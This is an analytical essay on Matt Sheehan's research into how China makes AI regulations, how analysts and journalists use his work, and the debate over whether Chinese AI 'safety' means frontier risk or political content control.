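# Matt Sheehan's work on Chinese AI governance: its influence and its critics

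## What Matt Sheehan has argued about Chinese AI policy

Matt Sheehan is an American researcher who studies how China makes AI regulations and how its officials and scientists view the technology's dangers. He is a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, where he and Scott Singer direct the China AI Initiative. Some readers take his reports as evidence that Beijing partly means what it says about AI safety. China hawks, who favour a confrontational US policy towards China and distrust Beijing's assurances, reject that conclusion, though many of them criticise the general view without naming Sheehan.

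Sheehan lived in China from 2010 to 2016 and became the first China correspondent of the World Post, according to the Carnegie Endowment's profile *Matt Sheehan*. He then led research on Chinese technology at MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, and in 2019 published a book on the ties between China and California. In *Matt Sheehan on China’s AI Policies*, an April 2026 interview with the podcast Differentiated Understanding, he said he spent 2017 to 2020 mostly comparing American and Chinese AI capabilities and turned to regulation in 2021, when Beijing began to issue rules. He called this a bet that if Chinese companies stayed at or near the frontier, the rules they worked under at home would also matter abroad.

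### The policy funnel

Sheehan explained those rules in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023). He complained that Western commentators either dismissed Chinese AI regulations as rules that Xi Jinping, China's leader, could ignore at will, or used them to support arguments about geopolitical rivalry, and that few read the texts. His method was to "reverse engineer" a finished regulation by breaking it into its terms and requirements and tracing each one back to the people who first proposed it.

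Between 2021 and 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, led the writing of China's first three binding regulations on algorithms and AI. The leadership created the CAC in 2014, and the agency has always focused mainly on online content. It belongs to the Chinese Communist Party's bureaucracy and also has a government identity.

| Regulation | Draft | Final text | What prompted it | Some requirements |
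|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | December 2021 | News apps in which algorithms, and no longer editors, chose the stories | A right to switch recommendations off; limits on price discrimination; protection for workers whose schedules an algorithm sets |
| Deep synthesis (AI-generated or AI-altered media) | January 2022 | November 2022 | Deepfakes | Labels on synthetic content; real-name registration of users |
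| Generative AI | April 2023 | July 2023 | ChatGPT | "True and accurate" training data and output in the draft; softer terms in the final version |

All three require AI output to stay within the Party's political limits, and developers must file information with an algorithm registry and complete a security self-assessment. Sheehan ranked control of information as the rules' first goal, followed by addressing AI's social and economic effects on people in China, and then leading the world in the technology. He considered global leadership in regulation only a "nice-to-have". The goals he listed in 2023 did not include addressing catastrophic risk from advanced AI.

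Sheehan calls his model of the process the policy funnel, and it has four layers:

- **Real-world roots.** A new technology, business model or social problem creates a need for policy, while economic and political conditions limit what regulators can do about it.
- **Xi Jinping and Party ideology.** The worldview of Xi and the Party determines what officials count as a problem and how they understand it.
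- **The "world of ideas".** Academics, think tanks, journalists and corporate lobbyists argue over remedies.
- **Party and state bureaucracies.** Ministries compete for influence, and officials turn proposals into a legal text.

The actual process is less orderly than a funnel. Sheehan describes the layers as porous, with proposals moving back and forth between them, and thinks their order and importance vary by issue. For the first AI rules, he found that most of the activity took place in the world of ideas and the bureaucracies.

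That finding contradicts the common belief that Xi personally dictates AI policy. Sheehan called this the biggest American misconception in *America and China Are Racing to Different AI Futures*, an episode of the podcast Your Undivided Attention. In Sheehan's account, Xi sets the direction and others fill in the details, though nobody will push a rule that contradicts his stated wishes. Part of the evidence is that state media often credit Xi with directing policy in other fields but had not done so for AI. The regulations also lacked the uncompromising character of measures that Xi had made his own, such as the zero-Covid lockdowns. The stronger evidence is that Sheehan could trace particular provisions to individual scholars, reporters and companies.

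He did most of that tracing in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024). He searched state media for the first appearances of a term, read a slide deck that a technical committee posted online, and went through the screenshots in the CAC's user manual for the registry. He also talked to advisers who had helped draft the regulations. Those conversations matter most for explaining why the recommendation rules protect workers, a subject with no obvious connection to a content regulator. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published an exposé, based on the work of Chinese labour sociologists, about how algorithms pushed delivery riders into running red lights. The advisers told Sheehan that the public outcry over this article was the reason for the provisions.

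Sheehan does not treat the episode as a victory for the riders. Police often detained the leaders of delivery strikes in the same period, and he argues that, in general, the rules give Chinese citizens real protection from companies but none from the party-state.

Because this method starts from the provisions that survived, it identifies the people who succeeded but reveals much less about the proposals that officials rejected. Advisers may also overrate their own influence. Sheehan says that most drafting happens behind closed doors, so the funnel is best read as showing the channels through which influence can pass, without reliably measuring how much passes through each.

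### From a face-swap video to a regulation

The deep synthesis regulation illustrates the funnel, including how its stages can happen out of order. In February 2019 an internet user called Face Change Bro posted a clip from a 1994 television drama in which he had replaced one actress's face with another's. The clip went viral, viewers argued about copyright and the ethics of AI, and within two days he had removed it and apologised. Two months later a subcommittee of China's legislature announced amendments to the civil code that would ban using information technology to fabricate a person's likeness. The subcommittee said "some ministries" had asked for action on face-swapping.

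This was a stopgap. Meanwhile, in early 2019, the CAC had asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which brings together companies, universities and government bodies, to form a technical committee on AI and online content. The committee held workshops with academics and platform companies, collected examples of deepfake software, and began to draft tests for detection tools.

Public alarm grew faster than the committee could act. Zao, a face-swapping app released in August 2019, became the most popular download in Apple's Chinese app store within days, and was soon criticized for its privacy risks. In November the CAC and two other agencies issued a rule that banned the use of deep learning to make "fake news" and required labels on fabricated audio and video. Sheehan thinks the rule was probably a slapdash response to Zao. Its scope and many of its requirements were vague.

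In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee included deepfakes and recommendation algorithms in a long list of legal problems to address by 2025, which Sheehan counts as a success for the CAC in promoting its own causes. The CAC now had a mandate for a fuller regulation. Its officials knew more about content control than about AI, so they relied on outside lawyers and engineers. Drafting a single regulation can involve more than a hundred experts. The CAC circulates a draft among its own bureaus and then other ministries before releasing it for public comment, and sends it back to the ministries afterward.

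The draft, published in January 2022, no longer used the word "deepfake". Tencent, the owner of WeChat, had commercial plans for AI-generated media and reason to fear a crackdown. In May 2020 its research institute had published a report arguing that "deepfake" stigmatised a useful technology and that "deep synthesis" was a better name. State media had never used the new term before that report. The CAC adopted it, along with a broad definition that covered text, images, audio and video. Sheehan could not establish how this happened. Tencent may have lobbied for the term, or officials may have picked it up from policy debate. He also suspects that the company's success partly backfired, because the broader definition may have helped produce a broader regulation.

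The CAC and two ministries signed the final text on November 25, 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later, and regulators soon decided they needed another rule.

The case is good evidence that people outside the leadership can change the wording and scope of a Chinese AI rule. It is weaker evidence about the Party's priorities, because the outsiders reshaped a rule that officials already wanted.

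### The turn to frontier AI risk

Sheehan had based the funnel on rules about online content. In *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (August 2024), he took up frontier AI risk, the possibility that the most capable AI systems cause large-scale harm, for example by escaping human control or helping to make pathogens. His argument follows a path similar to the funnel's, from experts to the Party leadership, though he does not mention the funnel.

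Sheehan had earlier been sceptical. Chinese leaders had long used a stock phrase about keeping AI safe, reliable and controllable, and from the context he took it to concern national security and sovereign control over the technology. He described the safety evaluations in the CAC's first regulations as a way to stop politically sensitive content and infringements of citizens' rights. He wrote that for most of the previous five years it had been unclear whether Chinese scientists or policymakers shared the Western worry about extreme risks.

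The developments that changed Sheehan's assessment began with warnings from scientists. In 2021 Wen Gao, who directs a major AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks. Gao and his co-authors warned that a system able to improve itself could far surpass human abilities, and that catastrophe would follow unless people took countermeasures. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner and perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China, spoke about such risks more often and more urgently from 2023. That October he co-wrote a paper with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, that raised the possibility of human extinction.

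These people had access to policymakers. When Sheehan wrote, Gao was the only scientist who had led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group. Lan Xue, another author of the October 2023 paper, chaired the science ministry's expert committee, which called in 2021 for AI to always remain under human control. Sheehan argues that senior academics have more influence on policy in China than their counterparts do in the United States, because they fill the government's advisory bodies while company executives keep a lower profile.

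Similar language then appeared at higher levels of government. In October 2023 Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles that repeated the demand for human control. A few weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier risks at a summit in Britain. Sheehan did not regard the signature as proof of concern about those risks, because Beijing also feared exclusion from international bodies and so had reason to attend regardless. He gave more weight to the Third Plenum decision, the Party's policy blueprint of July 2024, which called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence".

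This chain of influence is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than in the deepfake case, where Sheehan could trace a distinctive word from a company report into a regulation. In this case, he shows that worried scientists had access to leaders and that leaders later used similar language, but he does not identify an adviser or a document that connects the two. The scientists also disagreed among themselves. At a Shanghai conference in July 2024, Gao described artificial general intelligence as a distant possibility, while Yao called for an urgent shift of research towards safety.

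Sheehan qualified his conclusion. The Third Plenum decision and the official commentary on it gave a mixed picture, and it remained unclear which risks the Party had in mind or what it would do about them. Leading Chinese AI companies had published relatively little safety research, and the government had not officially said whether it would create a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Above all, China's leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States as about AI's risks, and catching up remained a top priority. Policy advisers liked to quote the Party maxim that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Sheehan expected safety work to increase alongside the race for capability, and he called binding international agreements "a long shot".

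### Control, growth and the 2025 framework

The funnel explains who shapes a regulation better than it explains why Beijing is strict one year and lenient the next. To explain these shifts, Singer and Sheehan (2025) proposed in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that China's leaders loosen the rules and use AI to drive growth when they feel technologically weak, then reassert control when they feel strong.

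In this account, the government regulated lightly and invested heavily from 2017 to early 2020. It then cracked down, at a time when leaders believed China had largely caught up in AI and the economy looked healthy, growing 8.4 per cent in 2021. The release of ChatGPT ended that confidence in late 2022, when the economy was in a slump. The CAC's first draft on generative AI had set standards for truth and accuracy that developers could not meet. Scholars objected publicly, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final version of July 2023 was milder. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning ministry, was the second signatory after the CAC, a sign that economic growth had gained a stronger advocate.

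Beijing also put off its plan for a comprehensive AI law. In 2023 Sheehan had thought a draft might appear that year or the next, so the delay counts against his forecast, though he had warned there were no firm deadlines.

The release of DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 disrupted the cycle, because Chinese AI now looked strong while the economy stayed weak. Singer and Sheehan declined to predict which way policy would go. They were less enthusiastic about the Third Plenum than some observers, noting that months had passed without clear signs of a government-linked safety institution. But they judged that frontier safety was a growing concern by 2025. Xi had warned the Politburo of unprecedented risks, sixteen companies had announced safety commitments, and a new Chinese association had presented itself as the counterpart of foreign safety institutes, with a credible claim to government support.

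That September two bodies under the CAC released version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a guide to nearly thirty risks and ways to reduce them. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that it covered open models, help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of human control much more fully than the first version had. For loss of control, it suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control". The framework is not binding, but Sheehan and Singer thought it reflected real thinking because its main audience appeared to be domestic. The CAC launched it at a Chinese cybersecurity week instead of waiting for the United Nations meetings the following week, and the first version had led to a draft plan for technical standards within four months. Some evidence suggested an international audience, including an official English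 translation and a stated aim of promoting international consensus. Sheehan and Singer expected content control to remain the top priority, and they wrote that China still gave more weight to the opportunities of development than to the risks, in practice as well as in rhetoric.

Sheehan took much the same position in the April 2026 interview with Differentiated Understanding. He said that talk and awareness of frontier risk had grown a good deal, but that China had no binding rules requiring safeguards against it. He was also fairly confident that Chinese companies tested their models far less intensively than OpenAI or Anthropic did. He called it naive to read concern about catastrophe into every official use of *anquan* (安全), the Chinese word for both "safety" and "security". He had very low expectations of a binding deal with Washington and preferred what he calls AI safety in parallel,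 in which each country improves safety for its own reasons and the two exchange limited information.

He found the lack of rules fairly normal, since companies and governments that are behind in a technology worry less about dangers that others will meet first. This is slightly at odds with the 2025 paper, in which he and Singer had placed DeepSeek-R1 at the global frontier. If being behind explains the missing safeguards, that explanation should weaken as Chinese developers catch up.

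## How analysts, journalists and officials use his reports

Sheehan's reports have become standard references for people who write in English about Chinese AI policy. Researchers cite them to explain how China makes its rules, and journalists call him when Beijing issues a new rule or Washington considers talks with Beijing. There is little public evidence that governments rely on the reports, and it does not show that any report changed an official decision.

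### Scholars and policy analysts

Academic citations of Sheehan's first report on the policy funnel began the month it was published, when *A Comprehensive Review and Systematic Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Regulation Policies* (2023) listed it. The paper also cited an article on AI governance that he and Matt O'Shaughnessy had published that February.

*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), which compares policy in the European Union, China and the United States, gives a better idea of what scholars take from Sheehan than a reference list, which shows only that they knew of his work. It cites him for the point that Chinese AI rules come out of an iterative process among mid-level bureaucrats, academics, companies and think tanks, "despite appearances of centralized government control". This summarizes his policy funnel but omits the limits that Xi sets, so a reader who knew the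 idea only from this paper might think the process more open than Sheehan does.

By June 2026, papers on narrower subjects were also citing his work. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026), a study of China and the UK, lists both of his long reports on regulation and an article on China's algorithm registry that he wrote with Sharon Du in December 2022.

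Other writers have built arguments on the funnel. In *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), an article on the website AI Frontiers, Calvin Duff analysed 61 Chinese media sources that discussed four Western essays on advanced AI. About 85 per cent of the sources took no position on what they described, and Duff found the coverage serious and generally sympathetic. The essays included "AI 2027", a scenario of a race to superintelligence, and "The Adolescence of Technology" by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Those two probably drew more than a million readers.

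Duff uses Sheehan's research to explain how a large readership could lead to influence on policy. In Duff's summary, the research suggests that Chinese academics, journalists and corporate researchers digest international debates and feed them into the regulatory process. Duff concludes that Western authors can make Chinese audiences more aware of the danger of losing control of AI, even without trying to reach them.

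Sheehan traced real cases of the mechanism, but Duff applies it to different people. Sheehan's examples were drafting advisers, Tencent and the magazine *Renwu*, while Duff's sources were mostly technology and finance outlets, popular WeChat accounts and threads on a question-and-answer site. There was little state-affiliated coverage. One state outlet picked up two of the essays, and a state-backed think tank discussed a third. Duff says only that such commentators "may have significant influence" over policymakers, and does not trace any Western idea to a Chinese rule.

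The same data suggest that the channel filters out some political content. Competition between the United States and China was a central theme of all four essays, yet only 43 per cent of the Chinese sources mentioned it. One financial news provider translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but dropped the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. If Western safety writing reaches regulators this way, its technical warnings will probably be better preserved than its political arguments.

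*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay published on Substack, opens with Sheehan's "world of ideas" to explain why scientists' opinions deserve study even though people often assume that Xi decides everything in China. It then examines the views of three scientists: Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence; Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory; and Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University. The essay claims only that their commentary can offer clues to where policy might go.

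The essay also assesses the quality of the scientists' ideas, which Sheehan's tracing leaves out. Huang co-wrote a 2021 paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence, apparently the same paper that Sheehan treats as an early warning from Wen Gao. The essay finds that the paper raises recognised problems, such as the difficulty of understanding and controlling advanced systems, but calls it meandering and perhaps confused. At one point the paper recommends evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AI human values, and in the next paragraph it calls the task extremely difficult. The scientists' words also don't always match what their institutions do. Zhou's laboratory supports one of the largest groups of safety researchers in China, but Huang, who signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, chairs an academy that has produced little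 safety research. Sheehan's account of frontier AI risk depends heavily on scientists' access to leaders, but a scientist with access may not have a worked-out plan to offer.

In 2026 advocates of talks with Beijing began to draw on his newer work. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says Sheehan "usefully phrased" the right framework as parallel discussions and actions, in which neither country makes its own safety measures conditional on the other's. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander appear to have written it, since PYMNTS, a trade news site, attributes a Brookings article with the same argument to them. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites Sheehan to support the view that China might be ready for such discussions. The Brookings and Tech Policy Press articles describe techniques for controlling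 AI agents in nearly identical words, so they may share an author and should not be counted as two separate endorsements.

### Journalists and broadcasters

Interviewers' questions to Sheehan have changed over time. In 2023 they mostly asked how China makes its AI rules. The Wire China, an online magazine, interviewed him that August, a few weeks after the final rules on generative AI came out, and introduced him through his new report. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, carried an episode about the report from ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider's podcast. In his introduction, Schneider asked how the public, companies and academics end up "directly influencing" some of China's most important regulations, taking the report's main finding as his premise. Schneider also hosted Sheehan with Hadrien Pouget, a Carnegie colleague who had written about EU rules. That episode, which Lawfare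 also carried, covered regulators around the world and collaboration between American and Chinese researchers.

By 2024 the subject was shifting to what Chinese elites think about the dangers of AI. That July, Sheehan appeared on a panel at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and afterwards he spoke to Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media. Colville first asked about the discussion of AI safety among Chinese elites, and Sheehan replied that there had been "a huge change in the last 18 months or so". Colville later wrote more critically on the subject.

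Interest in the policy process continued. *Mapping Chinese AI Regulation with Matt Sheehan* (2025), an episode of the AI Policy Podcast from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, runs for 69 minutes. According to the programme notes, about 38 of those minutes cover how China's AI policymaking has evolved, and about 18 cover China's changing attitude to safety.

In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, a Bloomberg opinion column, Catherine Thorbecke (2026) argued that official talks with China should aim to let each side see what the other fears and how it is responding. Thorbecke quoted Sheehan's warning that without such visibility leaders on both sides "will understandably assume the worst", and his view that self-interest will drive each country's decisions on safety. The website Jewish World Review reprinted the column on September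 10.

Thorbecke took an argument from Sheehan, but the column's facts about China came largely from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety and governance. Concordia had reported that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier safety rose by roughly 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026, and that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results with any release over the past year. Sheehan's role had changed since 2023, when interviewers drew on his findings about how the CAC drafts rules. Thorbecke relied instead on his judgement of how leaders will behave.

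### Why the reports spread

Timing helped the first report, which Carnegie published on July 10, 2023, because China released its final rules on generative AI later that week. Part of the report was out of date within days, since Sheehan had analysed the stricter April draft, but editors now had a reason to want someone who could explain the change. Debate in Washington also created demand for someone who had read the Chinese rules. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was preparing to regulate AI and had called China's efforts a "wake up call to the nation", a remark Sheehan quoted as an example of American politicians using Chinese rules to advance their own agendas.

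The report was also easy to reuse because it gave people who compare legal systems the categories they need, in plain English. Sheehan argued that other countries could learn from the structure of China's rules whatever they thought of the content, since disclosure requirements, model audits and technical standards can serve either censorship or democratic oversight. He described the Chinese approach as "vertical", meaning that each regulation covers one group of applications, and contrasted it with the EU's "horizontal" AI Act, which tries to cover them all. He also pointed out that China had made the individual algorithm its basic unit of disclosure, so some companies had to complete more than five filings for a single app.

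His use of Chinese sources also contributed to the uptake of his work, though translation alone does not explain it. Sheehan credits an international community of scholars with greatly improving the study of Chinese technology policy over the previous decade. By 2023, he wrote, analysts often published translations of new documents within days. Accounts of where the provisions had come from were still hard to find. The Center for International Relations and Sustainable Development, based in Belgrade, helped the report reach more readers by publishing an adapted version.

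The Carnegie Endowment has since tried to enlarge the field through its *China AI Initiative*, which produces research and aims to convene experts from the United States, China and elsewhere and to "build the wider community of analysts and institutions" that study Chinese AI. The initiative's staff and affiliates work on robotics, industrial policy and biosecurity as well as regulation, and Singer convenes Track II dialogues between American and Chinese non-officials. In March 2025 Carnegie published a commentary by Sheehan, Singer and several outside researchers, including Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse of Concordia AI.

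The community is small, which weakens the citations as evidence. Thorbecke's column draws on Sheehan and on Concordia, whose staff had been Sheehan's co-authors the year before. Duff's supervisor was Oliver Guest, a co-author of *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, which Carnegie published, and Duff also thanks Zilan Qian, a nonresident scholar at Carnegie, for comments. These ties don't make their work wrong, and colleagues who read Chinese are the people most likely to catch a mistake in it. But ten articles that cite Sheehan on the policy process should not be counted as ten confirmations of his findings, because most of them rest on his reading of the documents and on conversations that nobody else can check.

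### Official use

According to *About Matt* on Sheehan's personal website, many government agencies have cited his research, including the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the US government. The commission closed in 2021, before he published his reports on regulation, so it could only have cited his earlier work.

The British Parliament has studied Chinese AI regulation without relying on Sheehan. In October 2023, three months after the first report, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee held a session on how the EU, the United States and China were regulating large language models. Its witness on China was Paul Triolo, a consultant affiliated with CSIS. The paragraph on China's approach in the House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI*, published in February 2024, relied on Triolo and on written evidence from the academic Xuechen Chen, and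 did not cite Sheehan.

One committee is a small sample, and witness lists depend on who is available. Still, the paragraph describes rapid, iterative measures followed by stricter codified rules, which is close to what Sheehan had written about narrow regulations building towards a general AI law. Triolo may have reached that view independently, or specialists may have widely shared it by then. Either way, officials can absorb an analysis like Sheehan's without seeing his name, and private briefings produce no citations. Citation counts could therefore understate his influence on governments.

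The clearest recent opportunity for Sheehan's work to have influence was the decision by Washington and Beijing to resume official talks on AI safety after a two-year gap. But the Brookings article followed a meeting between Trump and Xi, and Thorbecke wrote after the two governments had said the talks would resume. Both used Sheehan's ideas to recommend how to conduct talks that the governments had already chosen to hold.

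Sheehan set a fairly demanding standard for claims of influence. He traced Tencent's term "deep synthesis" into a regulation but still would not say how it got there. The word "parallel" has passed from his writing into a think tank's recommendations, but nobody has publicly traced it, or anything else in his reports, into a government's decision.

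## Do China's AI rules serve safety or political control?

Some sceptics think China's AI rules hardly matter, because the Party can disregard them whenever it likes. Others think the rules matter a good deal, but mainly as censorship. Sheehan has a reasonable answer to the first group, but his best evidence is that regulators constantly test AI models for forbidden content, which is what the second group would expect.

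### Whether the Party can ignore its own rules

In 2023 Sheehan criticised the dismissive view of the rules without naming anyone who held it. He granted that it had some basis but argued that the rules still change products. Companies have to build AI that meets the requirements, researchers look for techniques for complying, and Chinese firms then export the resulting default settings. He expected this to affect language models in Indonesia and self-driving cars in Europe.

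That answers a slightly different point, because the sceptics say the rules do not bind the Party and Sheehan says they bind companies. Both could be right. The effects abroad were also predictions. He needed evidence that officials make companies comply to show that the rules had force at home, and in 2023 he had only a little. CAC staff had met companies to discuss their algorithm filings, but reportedly "displayed little understanding of the technical details", and the companies' representatives resorted to metaphors.

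Sheehan had more evidence to draw on a year later, when Colville (2024), in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, asked him why compliance was so uneven, with only some companies watermarking AI-generated video and some models producing deepfakes of politicians. Sheehan called this "classic Chinese regulation", in which officials put a lot on paper and then "selectively enforce it to achieve their ends". He suggested that if an unlabelled fake misled people and went viral, the CAC might punish the platform for the missing label, but that it might not mind if influencers cloned themselves to avoid recording a new video every day. His account partly supports the sceptics, because it implies that the wording of a rule is a poor guide to who gets punished.

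In the same interview, Sheehan said that before he went to Shanghai in July 2024 he had expected the CAC to be fairly relaxed, because it had softened its generative AI rule and the political mood favoured growth. Entrepreneurs he met there convinced him that, although the CAC had eased off since early 2023, it was still "very, very hands-on", testing models constantly and adjusting what counted as unacceptable content "every day, every week". This evidence is second-hand, and companies have some reason to complain about their regulator, but the CAC was testing these entrepreneurs' own products.

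Later enforcement fits his account. Mills (2026) reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that the CAC penalised several apps, including ByteDance's Jianying and Jimeng AI, for breaking its labelling rules. Sheehan had said in 2024 that a "big crackdown" on unlabelled content might come one day. It is unclear whether the CAC chose these cases for their political harm, as his theory of selective enforcement would predict.

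### Colville's objection

The claim that the rules are not enforced therefore looks wrong, at least for content. Alex Colville, who had conducted the 2024 interview, focused on content in a July 2025 article for the China Media Project. He objected to what he saw as a spreading belief among Western researchers and AI developers that Chinese views on safety were converging with their own, and he named Sheehan as one of the people behind it.

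Colville also named two others, and the three had made different claims. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had written that China "cares about the same safety risks as us". Scott Singer had found a "surprising consensus" between Chinese and American developers on the need for safeguards. In Colville's own summary, Sheehan had argued only that the ambiguous term "AI safety" in Chinese policy documents had started to include international concerns, especially about existential risk.

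Colville's main evidence was a national standard for generative AI services, which he attributed to the CAC. He dated it to March 2025, though the text, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is dated April 25 and took effect on November 1. The standard covers 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values" such as undermining national unity and endangering national security. Developers must filter their training data. They must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it at least monthly, and use it for red-teaming, which means asking a model awkward questions to check whether its answers are acceptable.

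One of the bodies behind the standard helped to write a set of sample questions that make it clearer what counts as acceptable. In them, advocating human rights can count as a threat to state power, and academic research or public art can count as "terrorism and extremism". Colville acknowledged that some of the 31 risks match international standards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, made the same point about the 2024 document that preceded the standard, citing algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement.

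Although the State Administration for Market Regulation classes the standard as "recommended", Colville says no company can legally launch a model in China without first filing it with the CAC and meeting the agency's standards.

He also asked chatbots from Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's chatbots named no programmes and praised the government's cultural work. Alibaba's recommended some, along with government-sponsored ones. Zhipu's chatbot, when asked about Taiwan's democratisation, denied that any such process existed.

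This small test shows that approved Chinese models follow the Party's line, which nobody in the dispute denies. But a censored model can still be dangerous, and the test cannot show whether the same companies also check their models for deception or for help with making pathogens.

### The company pledge

The harder part of Colville's argument concerns the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, a pledge that seventeen Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, had compared it with the commitments that mostly Western developers made at a summit in Seoul earlier in 2024. Both groups promised to red-team their models for severe threats, be open about what the models could do, and set up internal structures to keep them safe. Some of the wording was identical, and Singer thought the Seoul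 commitments had probably inspired the Chinese text.

Colville answered that ten of the seventeen signatories had also contributed to the CAC's standard. He therefore considered the standard a fair guide to what the companies meant by "safety" in the pledge. On his reading, they meant a Party-led project that puts political security first.

The overlap is real but doesn't prove much. An industry alliance guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology organised the pledge, while the standard belongs to the CAC's system. A company can promise different things to different ministries. Colville also reported that two scientists who had co-written a paper on international AI safety with Sheehan and Singer contributed to the standard. He took this as further evidence that the standard represents Chinese thinking. It could equally mean that people who worry about frontier AI risk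 have some access to the CAC.

Singer had been more careful than Colville's quotations suggest. The Seoul signatories focused on red lines, meaning levels of dangerous capability that a model should not cross, and on what they would do if a model crossed one. Singer noted that the Chinese pledge differed on this point, and suggested that red lines might have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted AI to lift the economy. Without red lines, each company that promises red-teaming has to decide for itself what counts as a failure, and the most obvious source for a definition is the CAC's question bank.

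On July 26, 2025, the alliance and several research institutions released a revised version. According to *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, the revision added provisions on preventing frontier AI risks and on international cooperation. Both sides can cite these additions. If the drafters needed to add frontier risk, the original was less explicit about it than Singer's talk of consensus implied. But the change went in the direction Sheehan had described.

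### Sheehan's position on *anquan*

Sheehan does not appear to have publicly replied to Colville. His nearest later statement, the October 2025 article with Singer on version 2.0 of the CAC-backed safety framework, was not a reply.

Sheehan had already accepted much of the objection. In August 2024 he warned that the double meaning of *anquan* blurs extreme risks together with cybersecurity and "content security for sensitive political topics". He had also ranked control of information first among the regulations' goals, and had told Colville in the 2024 interview that when the Party spoke of AI safety in the past, it mostly meant ideological security and political stability. Colville's conclusion that political control is China's first priority is therefore consistent with Sheehan's view. They differ over how much weight to give the newer meaning of *anquan*.

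Sheehan overstated his case once in the same interview. He said the idea of AI safety then appearing in policy documents referred "quite specifically" to AI escaping human control or to catastrophes caused by the most powerful models. The CAC's standard is an obvious counterexample, and its forerunner had been public since February 2024. His article, published three weeks before the interview, had been more cautious on this point.

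That article relied mainly on Sheehan's close reading of the Third Plenum decision. The relevant clause, translated literally, is "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." It appears in a long section on national security, under a heading on public security governance that also covers disaster prevention and relief. It follows items on food and drug safety and the monitoring of biological threats. Sheehan inferred from this placement that the Party meant large-scale threats to public safety. He said "with confidence" that the clause was not about AI-generated content, because the decision covers that briefly in a separate section.

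The argument is good evidence of what the clause leaves out, but weaker evidence of what the Party did mean. The item immediately before AI is cybersecurity, and an AI failure in a hospital or a power grid would fit the list as well as a model escaping control. Official commentary was mixed. An explainer published with the decision mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, but none of the frontier risks that Western researchers discuss. A later opinion article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, called for research into "frontier safety technology" and for keeping general-purpose models controllable.

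Colville's own outlet, the China Media Project (2024), reached a similar conclusion in September 2024. It wrote that the decision showed AI safety moving rapidly up the Party's agenda, and that some Politburo members had acknowledged AI could be disastrous for humanity. Colville's 2025 article does not discuss the plenum. He is right about the standard and Sheehan is largely right about the plenum decision, but reading one document cannot settle what the other means.

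### Control against speed

In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Channing Lee (2026) of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, moved the argument from words to institutions. Lee criticised the general assumption that China and the United States are having the same debate. Lee argued that Americans weigh safety against speed and ask what a model might do, while the main tension in China is between control and speed: how to spread AI through the economy quickly without weakening the Party's hold on information, data and social order.

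Lee's "clearest evidence" was a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, in a magazine linked to the CAC. Chen identified six categories of risk, starting with political security. He warned that hostile forces could use fake video and automated accounts to wage "public-opinion warfare", and that a convincing fabrication about a senior leader could set off unrest. He also warned about cyberattacks, foreign espionage, data leaks and restrictions on China's access to technology, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). His remedies included a platform for monitoring AI risks, but he did not propose slowing development. In Cowhig's translation (2026), Chen calls innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement".

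Chen takes the most capable models seriously. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that he named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as possible dangers to China's critical infrastructure. But there he was describing a threat to China from American models, not the danger of a model that no one controls. An intelligence minister might be expected to see AI this way, so the essay is better evidence of his ministry's views than of the whole leadership's.

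Lee divided the bureaucracy in the same way, with the CAC and the Ministry of State Security on the side of control and the economic planning and industry ministries on the side of speed. The State Council's plan for spreading AI sets targets of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Lee admitted that the division is not clear-cut, since the industry ministry co-issued the rules on labelling AI content.

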